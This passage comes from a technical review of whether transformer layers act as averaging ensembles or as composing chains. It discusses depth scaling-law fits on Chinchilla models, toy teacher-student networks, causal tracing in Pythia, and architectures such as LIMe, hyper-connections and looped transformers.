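This is Krogh and Vedelsby's identity rearranged, with diversity equal to $(1 - 1/L)(A_L - C_L)$. As Peng and colleagues point out, the identity doesn't imply that error falls with $1/L$, because $A_L$ and $C_L$ can change with depth. If the layers of a 50-layer model had an error correlation of 0.28 instead of 0.2, its error would be 0.294, slightly higher than that of the 10-layer model in the table. Whether loss falls in inverse proportion to depth therefore has to be measured.

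### Fitting the loss to depth

Liu and colleagues looked for this pattern in models from the Chinchilla study, a set of language models that DeepMind trained in 2022 at many sizes and on different amounts of text. They assumed that width $m$, depth $\ell$ and the number of training tokens $D$ each add a separate term to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = L_0 + a\,m^{-\alpha} + b\,\ell^{-\beta} + c\,D^{-\gamma}.$$

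The exponents $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how fast each term falls, and the constant $L_0$ is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The fit excludes the 40 points with the highest loss and uses the remaining 203. It gives a depth exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, a width exponent of 0.98 ± 0.08 and a data exponent of 0.30 ± 0.01. A depth exponent of 1 means that doubling the number of blocks halves the depth term and leaves the rest of the loss unchanged.

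The formula fits well, with an average relative error of 0.4 per cent, and was equally accurate on held-out points. The depth exponent is still the least certain of the three. In the Chinchilla models, deeper networks are also wider, so it is hard to tell whether depth or width caused an improvement. A good fit also doesn't show that the depth term has to be a power law, and other theories predict that it falls exponentially.

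Two further checks gave exponents closer to 1. Excluding the first and last blocks from the count, because they behave differently from the others, gave 1.1 ± 0.2. Repeating the original fit on 200 random resamples of the data gave a mean of 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The second result is puzzling because resampling should give roughly the same centre and spread as the original estimate. It may reflect the optimiser used to fit the curve more than the data.

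If both exponents are about 1, width and depth should grow in proportion to give the lowest loss for a given number of parameters. The number of parameters $N$ is roughly proportional to $m^2\ell$, so it then grows with the cube of the depth, and both terms fall as $N^{-1/3}$. This is close to the exponent of 0.34 that the Chinchilla study found for overall model size. The agreement supports the fit only indirectly, because the depth of the Chinchilla models grows with roughly the two-thirds power of their width rather than in proportion to it.

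### Smooth and irregular teachers

Mechanisms other than averaging can also produce an exponent of 1, so Liu and colleagues trained small networks in which they controlled what the networks had to learn. Each "student" network, with 6 to 48 layers, learned to reproduce the output of a 128-layer "teacher". All were residual networks of the same width, built from MLPs without attention. One kind of teacher applied the same MLP in every layer, so its hidden state followed a smooth path. The other kind had independent random weights in each layer, and its hidden state moved like a random walk.

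If the path is smooth, a step of length $1/\ell$ has an error of about $1/\ell^2$. If the errors of the $\ell$ steps are independent, their sum is about $\sqrt{\ell}$ times the error of one step, so the final state is off by about $\ell^{-3/2}$. The loss depends on the square of this distance, so it should fall as $1/\ell^3$. If the path is a random walk, a student with fewer layers than the teacher can't follow it step by step. The student can do better by having every layer estimate the whole transformation and contribute $1/\ell$ of it. Independent errors in these contributions add up to about $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, so the loss should fall as $1/\ell$.

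The students of irregular teachers had exponents close to 1 throughout. With a smooth teacher, the exponent ranged from 1 to 3, depending on how concentrated the teacher's output probabilities were. When the probabilities were spread out, training finished and the exponent rose from about 1 early on to about 3. When most of the probability was on a few outputs, the students were still improving after 80,000 steps and the exponent stayed lower. Giving the students a more accurate stepping method raised the exponent to about 4 with a smooth teacher, as expected if the method's smaller discretisation errors were the limit, but left it near 1 with an irregular teacher.

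An exponent of 1 in language models could therefore mean averaging or a smooth process that the models haven't finished learning. Liu and colleagues favour averaging because they want to explain loss after convergence. But concentrated targets kept the students from converging, and language models also learn from very concentrated targets, since each position in the training text has one correct next token.

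The directions of the updates might show whether the layers follow a smooth path, since steps along such a path should point in similar directions. In Pythia-410m, neighbouring updates $\Delta h_l$ and $\Delta h_{l+1}$ are at large angles to each other, but the researchers note that they had no reference for how small the angle should be. Their student models can serve as a reference. Updates were better aligned with a smooth teacher than with an irregular one, but even with the smooth teacher the angles were far from zero. The large angles in Pythia are therefore evidence against smooth dynamics, but weaker evidence than they first seem.

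### Averaging in attention layers

The toy networks have no attention, and Liu and colleagues leave open why a language model's layers would act as an ensemble. Peng and colleagues suggest that softmax in attention is one cause. Their small models receive a list of labeled inputs and one unlabeled input. In the harder of two tasks, the correct answer is the average of the labels of the two listed inputs most similar to the unlabeled one.

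With softmax, every layer can concentrate its attention on the relevant inputs and learns to do roughly this. For every type of data tested, the loss fell towards a floor in approximately inverse proportion to depth. The correlated part of the error, $C_L$, settled at a constant because all layers have difficulty producing softmax weights of exactly one half, one half and zero in every context. Without softmax, attention couldn't single out the relevant inputs, and the loss stopped improving after one or two layers. In one setting, the loss floor was 23.1 without softmax and 1.3 with it.

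The design makes averaging almost inevitable, though, because every layer receives the same unchanged list and the model multiplies each layer's output by $1/L$ before adding it. The layers therefore can't build on one another. When the researchers let each layer use the states that earlier layers had produced, the loss showed a similar trend, but they don't consider the split into $A_L$ and $C_L$ the natural one for such a model. They also warn that the mechanism may not operate in full language models.

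### Chains of layers inside an ensemble

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated text. If "Eiffel Tower" has occurred earlier and the current token is "Eiffel", the head finds the earlier "Tower" and predicts it again. It can do so only because a head in an earlier layer has already marked "Tower" as a token that follows "Eiffel". Elhage and colleagues described this circuit, a well-known example of composition, in two-layer models. In the task that Peng and colleagues chose, small models perform only the second step, finding a match and copying what goes with it. Many layers can do that in parallel, but adding more heads that do the second step could not replace the head that does the first.

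Other results also imply that layers use each other's outputs. Janiak and colleagues studied heads that erase what a specific earlier head has written, and Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a block in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B changes later layers' updates a lot.

Composition and averaging can coexist if the layers form groups, with averaging inside each group and composition between them. Liu and colleagues say that their statistics can't exclude this possibility. If a 48-layer model is a single ensemble whose layers have independent errors of variance 1, the error of the average is 1/48. If the model instead consists of two ensembles of 24 layers that perform two successive functions, and their errors add up, the total is 1/24 + 1/24, or 1/12. Doubling the number of layers halves the error in both cases, so the exponent is 1 either way and can't be used to count the ensembles.

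To look for such groups, they used causal tracing, a method Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. They gave Pythia-12b the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" until the model no longer predicted "Seattle". They then restored the original hidden state at one layer and one position at a time. The prediction recovered when they restored the state at the landmark's name in an earlier group of layers, or at "downtown" in a later group. Published results for three other models show two similar groups, whose size grows roughly with the model's depth.

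This looks like a two-step chain, first recalling facts about the landmark and then extracting the city. Liu and colleagues also see signs of averaging within each group, because many layers can recover the answer and the strength of recovery varies irregularly between them. The evidence for averaging is weaker, because a hidden state is a running total, so information that one layer writes remains available after many later layers, whether or not they add to it. The test also rests on one sentence in one model, since the five smaller Pythia models gave "Seattle" almost no probability to begin with.

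Liu and colleagues compare the layers to "a committee of similar experts voting together" rather than a chain of specialists. The evidence fits at least as well with a chain of several committees, where the layers within each group average their errors and each group builds on the output of the one before.

### Giving attention access to earlier layers

If shared errors limit what depth can achieve, making layers more diverse should improve a model. Several recent methods change how similar the layers are and often improve performance, but in most cases something else changed too, so the improvement may not come from the change in similarity.

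An attention head uses vectors called keys to determine where to attend, and then mixes vectors called values. Normally it computes both from the current hidden states. *You Do Not Fully Utilize Transformer's Representation Capacity* (Gerasimov, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) introduces LIMe, a method in which each head instead uses a learned mixture of the keys and values from its own and all earlier layers.

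In models with about a billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens, LIMe lowered perplexity by about 1 per cent. The average score on seven tests rose from 50.3 to 54.2, but two of the tests account for over four fifths of this gain. In 360-million-parameter models, the average over nine tests rose only from 44.2 to 45.1. The improvement was larger in very deep models, where a 64-layer LIMe model had a lower training loss than an ordinary 128-layer model.

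Diversity improved only in the value vectors, which had higher entropy and made similar words easier to tell apart. The entropy of the hidden states didn't change significantly, and similar words were sometimes harder to tell apart there. The researchers therefore claim less collapse only for the values. Even the values' greater diversity may be a by-product of mixing many layers, which naturally produces more varied vectors than computing them from one layer.

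The simpler explanation for the gain is that a late head can use what an early layer computed without relying on every layer in between to preserve it. This makes it easier for later layers to build on earlier ones, whatever the effect on diversity.

### Several residual streams

Hyper-connections replace the single residual stream with $n$ parallel ones. Each module reads a weighted combination of the streams and writes its output back to them with learned weights. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, wanted to stop deeper layers from becoming too similar. In their 1-billion-parameter models, the inputs of neighbouring layers did become less similar, and the loss fell:

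| Model | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary residual stream | 2.811 |
| Hyper-connections, 1 stream | 2.819 |
| Hyper-connections, 2 streams | 2.802 |
| Hyper-connections, 4 streams | 2.781 |
| Hyper-connections, 8 streams | 2.778 |

With one stream, the model can adjust how much each layer's output counts, but this alone didn't help. The model improved with additional streams, which also give it more room to store intermediate results.

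The design itself partly causes the lower similarity. Suppose one stream holds (1, 0) and another holds (0, 1). If one layer reads the first stream and the next layer reads the second, their inputs have a cosine similarity of 0, even if the layers perform the same function and neither stream has changed. Zhu and colleagues take the lower similarity as a sign that each layer has more impact, but it could also reflect which streams the layers read.

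Later work found that models don't necessarily use the streams as intended. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, studied two successors of the method, mHC and mHC-lite, which restrict how the streams can mix to keep training stable. In models with four streams, one stream supplied most of the input to each block and received most of its output. After the first layers, the streams hardly mixed.

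The researchers then switched off mixing in five out of every six layers and retrained the models. Perplexity on text like the training data went from 26.22 to 25.93 in the medium mHC-lite model and from 24.51 to 24.54 in the large one. But on a different collection of web text, the large model did clearly worse, with perplexity rising from 50.95 to 55.15. Mixing between streams was therefore mostly unnecessary on text like the training data, but it may matter on other text.

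Alimaskina and colleagues suspected that the imbalance arose because all the streams start as identical copies. They let the model scale each copy slightly differently at the start. One stream then dominated less, and perplexity on text like the training data fell to 25.65 in the medium model and 24.29 in the large one. On other texts, perplexity mostly fell by about one to three points, though it rose slightly for the large model on the web collection. This experiment comes closer to testing diversity than the original comparison, because the rest of the architecture stayed the same, but it changes the diversity of streams rather than of layers.

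### Penalties and bottlenecks

A more direct method is to put diversity into the training objective. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Seq-VCR, a 2024 penalty that keeps a model's intermediate representations varied and significantly improved multi-step reasoning. But it acts on the variety of states within a layer, so its success doesn't show that layers should differ more from each other. Razzhigaev and colleagues used a penalty that made neighbouring layers' states more alike, and their models' scores also rose. If similar hidden states were harmful in themselves, one would expect the scores to fall.

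Changing the shape of the network can also affect how varied the states within a layer are. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) reports that models whose width changes with depth avoid much of the collapse seen in the middle layers of ordinary transformers and use their capacity more effectively. The paper suggests that an information bottleneck encourages this. A single token with a very large hidden state can produce much of the apparent collapse, so the result would be more convincing if it held with that token excluded.

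### Reusing and copying layers

Looped models run the same blocks several times, which should be a poor strategy if depth helps mainly by adding layers that differ. The layer-sharing versions of MobileLLM showed no clear gain from it. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) combines looping with hyper-connections and did better:

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 238 million | 14.65 |
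| Looped | 135.5 million | 14.85 |
| Looped, with small weight adjustments (LoRA) | 143 million | 14.77 |
| Hyperloop | 136 million | 14.40 |

The researchers had expected hyper-connections to help by making the representations less constrained. Perplexity was lower than in the plain looped model, but the states that a layer produced in successive loops were more alike. The weight adjustments, which let the loops compute different things, improved perplexity by only 0.08. The layers' errors could still have become less correlated, but greater diversity of hidden states can't explain the improvement.

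The depth-grown models of Kapl and colleagues also begin with similar layers, because each inserted block is a copy that at first computes the same function as the original. Later training can make the two diverge, so these models' fuller use of their later layers might come from the shared starting point or from the later differences. Kapl and colleagues contrast growth with looping, which repeats a fixed process. Comparing grown and looped models of the same width and depth would show how much letting the copies diverge helps, although the grown models would also have more parameters.
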